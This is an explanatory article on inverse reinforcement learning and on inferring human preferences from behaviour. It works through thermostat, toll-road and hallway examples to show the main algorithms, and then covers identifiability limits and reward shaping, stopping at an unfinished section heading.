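# Learning human intentions from observation: how systems infer what people want from behaviour, and the errors they make

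## What it means to infer a want from an action

Learning human intentions from observation means working out what people want by watching what they do. A film service infers this from clicks, a self-driving car from how a pedestrian approaches the kerb, and a learning thermostat from the settings its owner chooses. The best-developed method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which starts from a record of behaviour and looks for goals that would explain it. This is difficult because a single action usually fits several goals.

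Suppose someone turns a thermostat from 20 to 22 degrees on a winter evening. They may like a warmer room every night. They may have just come in from the rain and be comfortable at 20 again in an hour. They may have a guest who feels the cold. Or they may want 21 and think that a higher setting heats the room faster. On an ordinary furnace it doesn't, because the furnace runs at one speed and the dial only sets the temperature at which it stops.

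That last mistake is common. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed Michigan residents and found that some treated the thermostat like a gas pedal, believing that a higher setting gives more heat. From these interviews and two other small studies, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans hold at least part of this "valve theory". Aragon, James and Gauthier (2022), in *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, tracked radiator settings in 47 flats for a year. About half the households used the controls in a way that matched how the controls work, and roughly a quarter followed strategies of their own.

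Inferring a belief from a pattern of thermostat settings is risky, though. Kempton had two years of hourly logs from 26 New Jersey houses but no interviews, and conceded that the constant adjustments in one house could just as well come from a domestic dispute over the temperature. A high setting is also not always an error. Walls and furniture warm up more slowly than air, so someone who enters a cold house still feels cold when the air reaches the right temperature, and setting the thermostat higher for a while does make them more comfortable.

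An *intention* is the goal of one particular action, such as warming the guest. A *preference* is a lasting ranking, such as 22 over 20 on any evening when the person is alone. IRL represents both with a *reward function*, a rule that assigns each situation and action a number for how much the person wants it. Whether one rule can represent both depends on how the situation is described. If the description includes who is in the room, the rule can give 22 a high number when there is a guest and a low one when there isn't. If it includes only the hour and the temperature, the rule can only represent a setting chosen for the guest's comfort as the owner's own taste for heat.

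### States, actions and policies

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the versions of this problem in economics and machine learning. Both fields describe the person's situation as a *Markov decision process*. Its *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next, here the room temperature, the hour and who is at home. An *action* is something the person can do, here choosing a *setpoint*, the temperature that the heating tries to hold. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't also depend on earlier states or actions.

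The process also includes the reward function and a *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes rewards count for less the further off they are. With γ = 0.9 per hour, comfort ten hours from now counts about 35% as much as comfort now. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what someone does, or how likely they are to take each action, in each state.

The value of an action then has two parts:

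Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward of action a in state s. The second part matters a good deal for interpreting behaviour. Someone who turns up the heating at five for guests who arrive at six gets no immediate reward. An observer who considered only immediate rewards would wrongly conclude that this person wanted the heating on at five for its own sake.

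Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behaviour, so it needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption that links what a person wants to what the person does. According to Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, most IRL algorithms assume that people act optimally, that they are Boltzmann-rational (noisy in a specific way, with a formula given below), or that they follow causal entropy maximisation, a related model that also allows for noise in future choices. All three models assume that people do roughly what is best for them. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will write a fully accurate model outside very narrow domains, so some *misspecification*, a mismatch between the assumed model and how people really act,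 is normal.

One common reason people's actions don't match their preferences is that they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a viewer who tries a range of genres before settling on thrillers. A recommender that assumes the viewer's choices are near-optimal will mistake this early sampling for the viewer's taste.

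### Copying the action or inferring the goal

A machine can also copy behaviour without inferring a goal. Imitation learning fits a policy to recorded pairs of states and actions, without assuming that the actions were good. Suppose an owner gets home at six every day and sets the thermostat to 22 degrees. The copied rule is "at six, set 22". The inferred goal is a room at 22 degrees while the owner is home, and a system with this goal can start the heating at half past five, when the owner is still on the way home and can't do it. If the household moves to a flat with underfloor heating that takes three hours to warm up, the copied rule produces cold evenings, but a system with the goal can still warm the flat in time once it knows how the new floor behaves.

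The usual argument for inferring goals is that even a slight change in the environment will probably make a copied policy unusable, while the reward function carries over (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 simulation by Fu and colleagues in which an imitation method trained a four-legged robot "ant" to walk. The ant failed completely once two of its legs were disabled. A second method had learned a reward function separately from the mechanics of walking, and with that reward the ant developed a new crawling gait.

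The driving example is weaker support than it looks. Lu and colleagues found in 2023 that adding reinforcement learning to imitation cut safety failures by 38% compared with imitation alone. But engineers supplied the reward, so the result suggests that having a goal works better than pure copying, without showing whether a machine can infer that goal from how people drive.

A machine may not need to know a person's true goal if conditions stay the same. Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert it watches, judged by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. To do better than the person, however, a system has to rely on the reward function it inferred to determine which departures from the person's behaviour are improvements. If that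 inference is wrong, a more skilled system will end up further from what the person wanted.

### From one choice to a degree of belief

*Boltzmann rationality* is the behavioural model in which people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over every available action a′. The rationality parameter β sets how consistent the person's choices are. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and when β is large the person almost always takes the best one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explains that standard methods treat β as a single fixed number for the overall noisiness of someone's choices. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) calls the formula the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning. The formula is also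 used to train chatbots on people's comparisons between answers.

The exponential comes from an argument that Pitis traces to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. It assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is on offer. The odds of a over c must then equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, while the differences in value add up. An increasing function that turns sums into products has to be exponential. The assumption fails when options are near-copies of each other. If 20 and 22 are equally good, the formula gives each a probability of one half. If a button for 22.1 is added and is just as good, each gets one third, so the chance of a warm room rises to two thirds although nobody's taste has changed.

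Economists derive the same formula from different assumptions. As Rawat and Rust explain, they assume that the person always picks the best option but is influenced by things the observer doesn't know about, such as a headache, a draught or a visitor. If these hidden influences follow a certain lopsided bell curve (the extreme-value distribution) and vary independently from one occasion to the next, the person's choices look random to the observer, with exactly the probabilities the Boltzmann formula gives. Independence is a strong assumption, because a draught that affects how someone sets the thermostat on one occasion may still be there on the next.

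Let there be two settings, 20 and 22, and two hypotheses. Either the person prefers 22 by one unit of value, or they prefer 20 by one unit. Set β = 1 and start at even odds. Someone who prefers 22 will choose it with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73. Someone who prefers 20 will still choose 22 with probability 1/(e + 1), about 0.27. Bayes' rule weighs each hypothesis by how well it predicted what happened, so after one choice of 22:

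P(prefers 22 | chose 22) = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

Each further choice of 22 multiplies the odds by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. Three choices bring the odds to 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. How quickly the probability rises depends on β. With β = 2, a single choice would give 88%.

Suppose that a guest was there on all three evenings, and that the owner, alone, would have kept the room at 20. The arithmetic is the same, so the system assigns 95% probability to a false conclusion. If the guest stays for ten evenings, the odds in favour of that conclusion reach about 22,000 to 1. More data of this kind makes the error worse, because the calculation treats the ten evenings as independent evidence even though the same guest affected all of them. A settled belief in the valve theory would cause the same error, since it also pushes every choice in the same direction.

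Correcting the error takes as long as making it. Suppose the guest has left and the system now keeps the heating at 22 degrees by itself. Each *override*, a manual correction of an automatic setting, divides the odds that the owner wants 22 degrees by only 2.7. After ten misleading evenings, the owner has to turn the heating down ten times to bring the system back to even odds. If the owner puts on a T-shirt instead, the system gets no evidence of its mistake.

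It helps to add a third hypothesis, that the person prefers 20 when alone and 22 with guests. If all three hypotheses start with equal probability, then after three evenings with the guest, "always prefers 22" and "prefers 22 with guests" are at 49% each, and "always prefers 20" has fallen to 2%. This is a much better state of belief, but more evenings with the guest will never separate the two leading hypotheses, because they predict the same choices. This is a failure of *identifiability*, the property that unlimited observation would single out one reward function. A single evening alone at 20 raises the guest hypothesis to 71%, but the system can only make this inference if it can tell who is in the room and its designers thought of guests.

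### Where the idea came from

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences from their purchases, an approach now called revealed preference. Economists later extended this kind of inference to noisy choices and, in the 1980s, to sequences of decisions whose effects play out over time. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the corresponding problem for machine learning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with recognising from the start that the problem has no unique answer, even if the observer knows the optimal behaviour perfectly.

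Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) followed with three algorithms and a description of all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, that set always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, because any behaviour is optimal when every reward is zero. Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions that most sharply separate the observed policy from other policies. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead kept a probability distribution over reward functions, which is the thermostat calculation on a larger scale.

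### What different kinds of evidence can show

The evidence on how well such inferences work differs mainly in whether anyone knows the right answer. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, so it can establish that no number of evenings with a guest will distinguish between two hypotheses about what the guest wants. It doesn't establish how often real people meet those assumptions. Skalse and Abate's results are for infinite data, so they also leave open what happens with limited data.

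In a simulation, the researcher writes the reward function that represents what the person wants, and can therefore compute *regret*, which is how much worse an outcome is by that measure than the best one available. But the simulated person is a program that often follows the same behavioural model the researcher is testing. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 work by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard assumptions.

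Experiments use people in place of the program. The researcher can still know the goal by assigning it, for instance by asking participants to keep a room at 22 degrees, but a goal that someone holds for twenty minutes on instruction may not produce the habits and confusion that come with a want in daily life. Field studies observe people with real wants, but researchers have to infer those wants from overrides, complaints and interviews. Kempton's New Jersey logs show how little the settings explain without the interviews. Accident reports can establish that a system misread someone and describe the consequences, sometimes second by second. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because investigators rarely examine cases in which the system read people correctly.

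## How algorithms recover goals from behaviour

Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms guess a reward function, compute how a person with that reward function would behave, compare the result with the recorded behaviour, adjust the guess, and repeat. They differ in what they count as a match and in how they choose between reward functions that match equally well, which matters even when a person has only two options.

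### One driver and two toll roads

A driver can take a toll road that saves 10 minutes and costs 5 dollars, and does so on 80% of days. Suppose the driver's reward is a weighted sum: w for each minute saved, minus c for each dollar spent. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the logarithm of the odds of taking the toll road equals the difference in value between the toll road and the free one:

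10w − 5c = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39

This is one equation with two unknowns, so many answers fit. If w = 0.14 and c = 0, the driver doesn't care about money, and if w = 0.64 and c = 1, the driver values a minute at 64 cents. Another year of observation would make the 80% figure more precise, but it wouldn't show which answer is right.

On another regular trip, the same driver can save 5 minutes for 4 dollars, and does so on 40% of days:

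5w − 4c = ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41

The two equations together give w ≈ 0.50 and c ≈ 0.73, so a minute is worth about 69 cents to the driver. That lies between the prices of the two roads: 50 cents a minute for the first, which the driver usually pays, and 80 cents for the second, which the driver usually refuses. A second road that saved 20 minutes for 10 dollars would not have helped, because its equation is the first one doubled. The weights also depend on the assumption that β = 1. With β = 2, both would halve, but a minute would still be worth 69 cents.

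### Maximum margin

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the observed policy is optimal. In each state, the chosen action must therefore be worth at least as much as any alternative, which gives one inequality per alternative. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the inequalities for the case in which the reward depends only on the current state. The immediate reward is then the same for every action, so it cancels, and each inequality compares only later rewards.

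Many reward functions can satisfy these inequalities, so maximum margin methods choose the one with the widest gap in reward between the observed policy and the alternatives. They also limit the size of the rewards, because scaling them up would otherwise widen the gap. As Rawat and Rust explain, Ratliff and colleagues refined this in 2006 by requiring a larger gap for policies that differ more from the observed one.

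This method fails for the toll-road driver, because someone who behaves optimally and takes both roads must be indifferent between them. Indifference means that a minute is worth 50 cents on the first trip but 80 cents on the second. Both can hold only if the driver cares about neither time nor money, so the only reward function that makes this driver optimal is zero everywhere, which is useless. Real records usually contain this kind of inconsistency, either because people make mistakes or because the features leave out something they cared about.

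### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng used the reward function as a means of matching the expert's results. Their method describes behaviour by *features*, measurable properties such as minutes saved, dollars spent or collisions. The *feature counts* of a policy are the average discounted totals of each feature it accumulates. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature counts. Two policies with equal counts are therefore equally good under any weights, including the expert's unknown ones. On the first toll road, the driver's counts are 8 minutes saved and 4 dollars spent per day.

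The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a small advantage over every policy in the collection. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of demonstrations required depends on the number of features and doesn't grow with the number of states.

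"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) tested its algorithm on a simulated motorway, where one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm reproduced every style, including a "nasty" one whose aim was to hit as many cars as possible. It did this by learning weights, which are positive for things the driver seems to want and negative for things the driver seems to avoid. Most were sensible, such as about −0.08 for collisions in the "nice" style and +0.23 in the nasty one, but some were not. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left one, yet the two lanes got almost identical weights (0.0078 and 0.0077). A driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars got a slightly positive weight for collisions. Errors like these would matter if someone reused the weights in a different setting.

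Inconsistent behaviour is still a problem. To match the toll-road driver's 8 minutes and 4 dollars, the algorithm can mix two policies, "always pay" on 80% of days and "never pay" on the rest. This gets the totals right, but each policy is optimal for different weights, so the mixture doesn't correspond to any one goal. In larger problems, many mixtures can match the same counts, and the method has no rule for choosing among them.

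### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 Bayesian method allows for noisy choices from the start. As in the thermostat example, it updates a probability for every reward function, starting from a *prior*, the function's probability before any data. There are far too many reward functions to list, so the method takes a random walk among them that visits each in proportion to its probability. With data from only the first toll road, the walk would move along the whole line 10w − 5c = 1.39. An advantage of this method is that its output shows the range of reward functions that remain plausible given the data.

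The prior determines which parts of that line are plausible, for instance by excluding people who enjoy paying tolls. Older methods also used priors, but implicitly. Rawat and Rust report that Ng and Russell's maximum margin answer is the most probable reward function under a prior that puts most rewards close to zero.

Bayesian IRL requires a lot of computation, and Gleave and Toyer (2022) noted in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments. Its model of behaviour is also inconsistent, because it assumes that people choose noisily now but values each action as if they would choose perfectly from then on.

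This can make the model assign different probabilities to equally good routes. Suppose the driver first chooses between a town road and a ring road. The ring road leads to a junction with the first toll road and a free road, and the free road takes exactly as long as driving through town. With the weights found above, the toll route is worth 1.39 and the two free routes are worth 0. The best route via the ring road is worth 1.39, so the model gives the ring road an 80% probability. At the junction, the driver pays the toll with probability 80%. The toll route therefore has a probability of 64%, the free ring route 16% and the town route 20%. The town route is more likely than the free ring route because it branches off earlier.

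### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this bias by assigning probabilities to whole paths:

P(path) = exp(total reward of the path) / Z

Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible paths. The three routes now have odds of 4 to 1 to 1, so the toll route has a probability of 67% and each free route has a probability of 17%.

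Many distributions over paths reproduce the observed feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula by choosing the one with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, because any other would favour some paths without support from the counts. This resolves the ambiguity left by feature matching and produces a single noisy policy. When the model predicted taxi routes in Pittsburgh, its routes shared 78.8% of the distance with the real route on average, against 77.3% for the action-by-action model.

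Giving equal paths equal probability isn't always right, though. If the city had ten more free routes of the same length, the formula would cut the probability of the toll route from 67% to 25%, even though the driver would still be trading 5 dollars for 10 minutes. A system that observed this driver paying the toll on most days would infer a much stronger dislike of delay than the driver has. Near-identical thermostat settings cause the same problem.

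Chance causes a more serious error. Gleave and Toyer describe a traveller who can take a slow, safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a loss of 100. If the path formula is just multiplied by the probabilities of the random events, the model treats a lucky trip as something the traveller can choose for a fixed penalty, here ln 2, or about 0.69. If delayed rewards are discounted heavily enough, the model then predicts that the traveller will gamble, although the safe path is always better on average. The same mistake distorts inference, because a model that understates the danger makes a traveller who sensibly avoids the shortcut seem to have a special dislike of it.

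### Maximum causal entropy, step by step

Ziebart's 2010 version, maximum causal entropy IRL, fixes this by counting only the randomness in the person's own choices. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the change as removing the "bonus entropy" that comes from random events in the environment. The method looks for the policy π that solves a constrained problem:

maximise the expected value of −Σ γᵗ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)

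subject to: expected feature counts under π = average feature counts in the demonstrations

The sum runs over time steps t. Each term depends only on the current state and action, so the person can't respond to events that haven't happened yet.

To solve such a problem, mathematicians attach a penalty weight to each constraint, known as a Lagrange multiplier. Here that means one weight for each feature, collected in a list θ. Gleave and Toyer show that for any fixed θ the best policy satisfies three equations, in which φ(s, a) is the list of features of an action and θ·φ is their weighted sum:

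Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first two equations are the *soft Bellman equations*. They have the same form as the equations for an optimal decision-maker, with θ·φ in place of the reward, so one can read the penalty weights as a reward function. The difference is in V, which for an optimal decision-maker is the value of the best action. The "soft" V is a little higher because it also includes a contribution from the other actions. The third equation is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

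The algorithm then repeats three steps.

The **backward pass** solves the equations from the last decision to the first. With θ = 0.50 per minute and −0.73 per dollar, paying at the junction is worth 1.39 and the free road 0, so V at the junction is ln(4 + 1) ≈ 1.61. With no discounting, the ring road is worth 1.61 at the start of the trip and the town road 0. The driver takes the ring road with probability 5/6, or 83%, and then pays with probability 80%. This gives 67%, 17% and 17% for the three routes, which matches the path formula because only the driver's choices are random in this example.

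The **forward pass** starts at the beginning of the trip and uses the probabilities to work out how often the driver reaches each place on the map. The toll road gets 67% of trips, so the predicted averages are 6.7 minutes saved and $3.33 spent per trip.

The **gradient step** moves each weight in proportion to the observed count minus the predicted count. Suppose the record shows a driver who pays the toll on 60% of these trips, saving 6 minutes and spending 3 dollars on average. The differences from the predicted counts are −0.67 for minutes and −0.33 for dollars. With a step size of 0.01, the weight on minutes falls from 0.505 to 0.498 and the weight on dollars from −0.732 to −0.736. The predicted share of toll trips drops from 66.7% to 64.8%. The algorithm repeats this step until the observed and predicted counts match.

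Gleave and Toyer prove that these steps also maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions, so a neural network can replace the weighted sum of features. The argument from entropy no longer applies in that case, but they report that the method still seems to work well in practice.

Matching the counts determines the policy but not always the weights. If the algorithm starts from zero weights and sees only the first toll road, every trip on it both saves 10 minutes and costs 5 dollars, so each gradient step raises both weights, in a ratio of two to one. The algorithm stops at +0.11 per minute saved and +0.055 per dollar spent. These weights predict the 80% exactly, but they wrongly imply that the driver enjoys paying tolls. Data from the second road would correct the error. The proofs in the next section show that in other problems, no amount of data from the same environment can correct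 such errors.

### Adversarial methods

The backward pass requires a list of all states and the transition probabilities between them, which nobody has for a robot arm or a video image. Guided cost learning, introduced in 2016, estimated the sum over all paths from a reweighted sample of them and represented the reward with a neural network.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from the same year, avoids the calculation. It trains a policy against a *discriminator*, which estimates whether a given state and action came from the demonstrator or the policy. The policy receives reward for actions that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. GAIL copies behaviour well, but it doesn't recover a reward function that works in other environments. If training succeeds completely, the policy's behaviour becomes indistinguishable from the demonstrator's, and the discriminator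 outputs one half for everything, which gives no information about what the demonstrator wanted. Before that point, its scores depend on how often each situation comes up in the training environment, so they can't serve as a goal in another one.

Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues published in 2018, gives the discriminator a particular form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

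Here s′ is the next state. When D is one half everywhere, f must equal ln π(a | s). If the demonstrator follows the soft Bellman equations, ln π(a | s) equals Q − V. Without random events, Q − V equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form as f. So g can represent the reward while h represents the long-term value of each state. AIRL was the method used to train the simulated ant to crawl after it lost two legs.

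Fu and colleagues proved that g recovers the reward, up to a constant, if the environment has no randomness and the reward depends only on the state. A toll is a cost of choosing a road, so the driver's reward is naturally described as depending on the action, which breaks the second condition. When rewards depend on actions, a change in h can cancel a change in g. Rawat and Rust describe one remedy, from a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people reading serial fiction. The study sets the reward for quitting at zero and works out the value of every other choice relative to it. If that assumption about quitting is wrong, the other values can be wrong too.

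Good scores for adversarial methods can also be misleading. Gleave and Toyer point out that in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose trial ends when it falls, a constant positive reward for every step is enough to produce competent-looking hopping. Some implementations force the learned reward to be positive, so they can do well at the task whatever they learn from the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer recommend testing on trials of fixed length, so that the robot can't earn more reward just by making the trial last longer.

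### The economists' version

Economists had reached nearly the same mathematics two decades earlier. In 1987, John Rust, co-author of the 2026 survey with Rawat, published a model of how a bus company's maintenance manager decides when to replace engines. Economists use such *dynamic discrete choice* models to infer what people value from a sequence of decisions. Rust assumed the same hidden influences that economists use to derive the Boltzmann formula for a single choice. Under that assumption, a sequence of choices follows the soft Bellman equations.

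The extra value in V has a different meaning in IRL than in the economic model. At the toll junction, V is 1.61, while the better road is worth 1.39. In IRL, the additional 0.22 is a bonus for acting unpredictably, though Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about unpredictability as such. In the economic model, the 0.22 is the benefit of waiting until the junction to decide, because on some days the driver will have a reason to prefer the free road.

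A navigation app could send the driver down the toll road every day. This would leave the driver about 38 cents a day better off if the free-road days are mistakes, but about 30 cents a day worse off if they reflect reasons the app can't see. Both explanations fit the record equally well, so the app's designer has to find out which is right some other way, such as by asking the driver.

Economists mostly use the results to predict how people would respond to untried changes, while IRL researchers mostly want a reward function for training a machine. Rawat and Rust cite an economic study that used the estimated preferences of Danish car owners to predict the effects of lower taxes on new cars. Economists solved some of the computational problems first. In 1993, Hotz and Miller showed how to estimate choice probabilities directly from the data and use them to avoid solving the whole decision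 problem again for every new guess about people's preferences.

Newer methods in both fields work from recorded transitions, without an explicit model of the environment. Rawat and Rust warn that these methods still assume people know the true probabilities of what follows each action. This assumption fails for a household that holds the valve theory of heating, the mistaken belief that a higher thermostat setting warms the house faster.

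### Goals that change partway through

All these methods fit one reward function to the whole record, but people switch goals. Suppose the toll-road driver is in a hurry on 80% of days and pays the toll on 95% of those days, but pays on only 20% of relaxed days. Overall, this driver also pays on 80% of days. The single set of weights from the first part of this section would describe an average of the two moods, predicting an 80% chance of paying every morning when the actual chance is either 95% or 20%.

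Early methods for inferring changing goals either let the reward drift smoothly over time or let the goal switch among a few options, with a probability that depended only on the current goal. Neither approach handles a switch caused by something that builds up gradually, such as fatigue. Another method, SWIRL, added a short window of past states, but the number of possible histories grows very quickly with the length of the window. In a maze with 127 positions, two steps of history make 16,129 combinations.

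Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of everything so far. At each step it outputs a probability for each of a fixed number of goals. The method then multiplies this by how well each goal explains the action:

P(goal k | action) ∝ (network's probability for k) × (probability of the action under k)

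If the network gives an 80% probability that a driver is in a hurry, this rises to 95% if the driver pays a toll and falls to 20% if they take the free road. The algorithm alternates between computing these updated probabilities and refitting the network and the reward functions. In the refitting step, each action counts towards a goal in proportion to that goal's probability.

Sheng and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent they had written themselves, so they knew the right answer. The agent moved around a grid and grew more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier. The method recovered both of its goals and tracked the build-up of frustration. They then applied the method to ten thirsty mice that had explored a dark maze for seven hours. With three goals, it predicted unseen behaviour better than SWIRL did (average log-likelihood −0.65 against −0.73, where closer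 to zero is better), and the goals looked like finding water, going home and exploring.

The evidence from the mice is weaker than that from the grid. Sheng and colleagues set the number of goals themselves, partly to allow comparison with earlier work, and chose the goals' names after seeing the results. They also penalised rapid switching in this experiment, which helps produce long, tidy episodes. Better prediction shows that the mice's behaviour depends on their history in a way that one fixed reward function doesn't capture, but it doesn't establish that a mouse has exactly three goals.

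A record can also mix the behaviour of several people. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) sort unlabelled paths into groups, run maximum entropy IRL on each group and mark as forbidden any places that everyone avoids. They tested the method on 20 simulated paths across a small grid, half from a walker who liked grass and half from one who liked rocks. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary squares that neither walker had any reason to visit.

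## What mathematics shows behaviour cannot reveal

If a system could watch someone indefinitely, with every situation recurring again and again, it could count how often the person takes each action and eventually learn their policy exactly. Inferring the reward function from that policy is a separate problem, as Cao and colleagues point out. It remains even when the policy is known exactly, because a policy contains fewer numbers than the reward function behind it.

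With n states and k actions, a reward function has n × k numbers, one for each action in each state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Because the probabilities in each state must add up to one, the policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n unknowns, one for each state, however much behaviour the system observes.

### Rewards that agree until someone swaps the doors

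For people whose choices follow the soft Bellman equations, Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy. If r is one of them, all the others have the form

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

Here h can be any function that gives each state a number. Researchers call this change *reward shaping*. It does not affect behaviour because whatever the formula adds when the agent enters a state, it subtracts when the agent leaves.

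Suppose a person in a hallway must choose between two doors. The left door gives a reward of 1 and leads to room 1, and the right door gives 0 and leads to room 2. Both rooms give 0, the person goes home afterwards, and there is no discounting. Now let h be −5 for room 1 and 0 everywhere else. Under the shaped reward function, the left door gives −4 and room 1 gives 5, while the right door and room 2 still give 0. The total reward is still 1 for the left route and 0 for the right. With β = 1, both reward functions therefore give a 73% probability that the person goes left.

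They describe very different people, though. One likes the left door. The other dislikes it, and puts up with it to get to room 1. The difference shows once someone swaps what is behind the doors:

| | Left route | Right route | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, before the swap | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Left |
| Shaped reward, before the swap | −4 + 5 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Left |
| True reward, after the swap | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Left |
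| Shaped reward, after the swap | −4 + 0 = −4 | 0 + 5 = 5 | Right |

After the swap, the person still goes left 73% of the time. A system with the shaped reward function predicts this only about once in 8,000 trips, and if it opened doors for the person, it would open the wrong door. Its predictions were perfect before the swap, so no test in the old hallway could have exposed the error.

This is consistent with the theorem Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. The added term in their theorem depends on the state the person actually reaches, so after the swap the −5 would move to the right door. A system that stores one number per door can't make that adjustment. A system that stores a number for each combination of door and room could, but it has no data on the left door leading to room 2, so its number for that combination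 would be a guess.

### Observations and assumptions that narrow the options

If the person still goes left 73% of the time after the swap, h must be the same for both rooms. The observer still can't rule out that both doors are worth 3 more than they seem and both rooms 3 less, because every route goes through one door and one room, so the two errors cancel. Seeing the person choose when the left door opens straight onto the street would settle that.

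Cao and colleagues prove more generally that observing behaviour under the same reward function in two environments, or with two discount factors, identifies the reward up to a constant, provided that the two cases differ enough. Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test for whether they do. Two environments with n states each have 2n unknown state values in total. A matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors must have rank 2n − 1, so that the reward can vary only by an added constant.

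An environment can pass this test and still be of little practical use. Suppose the doors lead to the wrong rooms on only 1% of days. The true reward function then predicts that 73.1% of choices will be left, the shaped one predicts 71.1%, and an observer would need roughly 2,000 choices to tell them apart. The theorem also requires the reward function to be the same in both cases. Comparing a patient household with an impatient one works only if they want the same things, and a person's tastes may change when they move house.

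Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments. They ignore differences between reward functions that don't matter, such as doubling every reward, and focus on those that more observation could settle. If the observer can choose any environment, the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states. If the choice is limited, a simple algorithm can pick the available environment that is expected to eliminate the most remaining reward functions. Choosing environments is realistic in a simulated task or a laboratory experiment, but much less so in someone's home.

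The alternative is to assume that the observer already knows the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, which supplies the n missing numbers and determines the other rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous", as a thermostat example shows. Suppose a room is either cold or warm and stays that way until the owner turns the dial. The owner gets 1 for each hour of warmth and 0 for each hour of cold, and finds turning the dial a slight nuisance, worth −0.5. The discount factor is 0.9 per hour. An engineer assumes that leaving the dial alone is worth 0 at either temperature, but it is worth 1 when the room is warm.

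Under that assumption, only one reward function fits the owner's behaviour. It gives 8.5 for turning the dial up in a cold room, −9.5 for turning it down in a warm one, and nothing for warmth itself. In this model, the owner turns the dial up for its own sake. The model predicts every choice correctly until the boiler breaks. The owner then mostly leaves the dial alone, but the model predicts that they will keep turning it up hour after hour.

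A deadline can expose this sort of mistake without a second environment. In the last hour before moving out, an owner who wants warmth has no reason to turn the dial, because the warmth would arrive too late, but an owner who simply likes turning the dial would still do it. Building on work by Kim and colleagues, Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour observed until a known end point can identify the reward function up to a constant. The reward must not change over time, the observer must know what the final state is worth, and the person must have enough different ways of spending the time. The observer also has to see many runs up to the deadline, which is rarely possible when the deadline is a house move.

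Some predictions are possible without resolving the ambiguity. If the left door in the original hallway starts to pay 2 instead of 1, every reward function that fitted the old behaviour predicts that the person will now go left 88% of the time. The ambiguity affects predictions about the hallway when the layout changes, but not when only the payments change. Rawat and Rust cite recent work on which predictions the ambiguity doesn't affect.

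### When the person may be irrational

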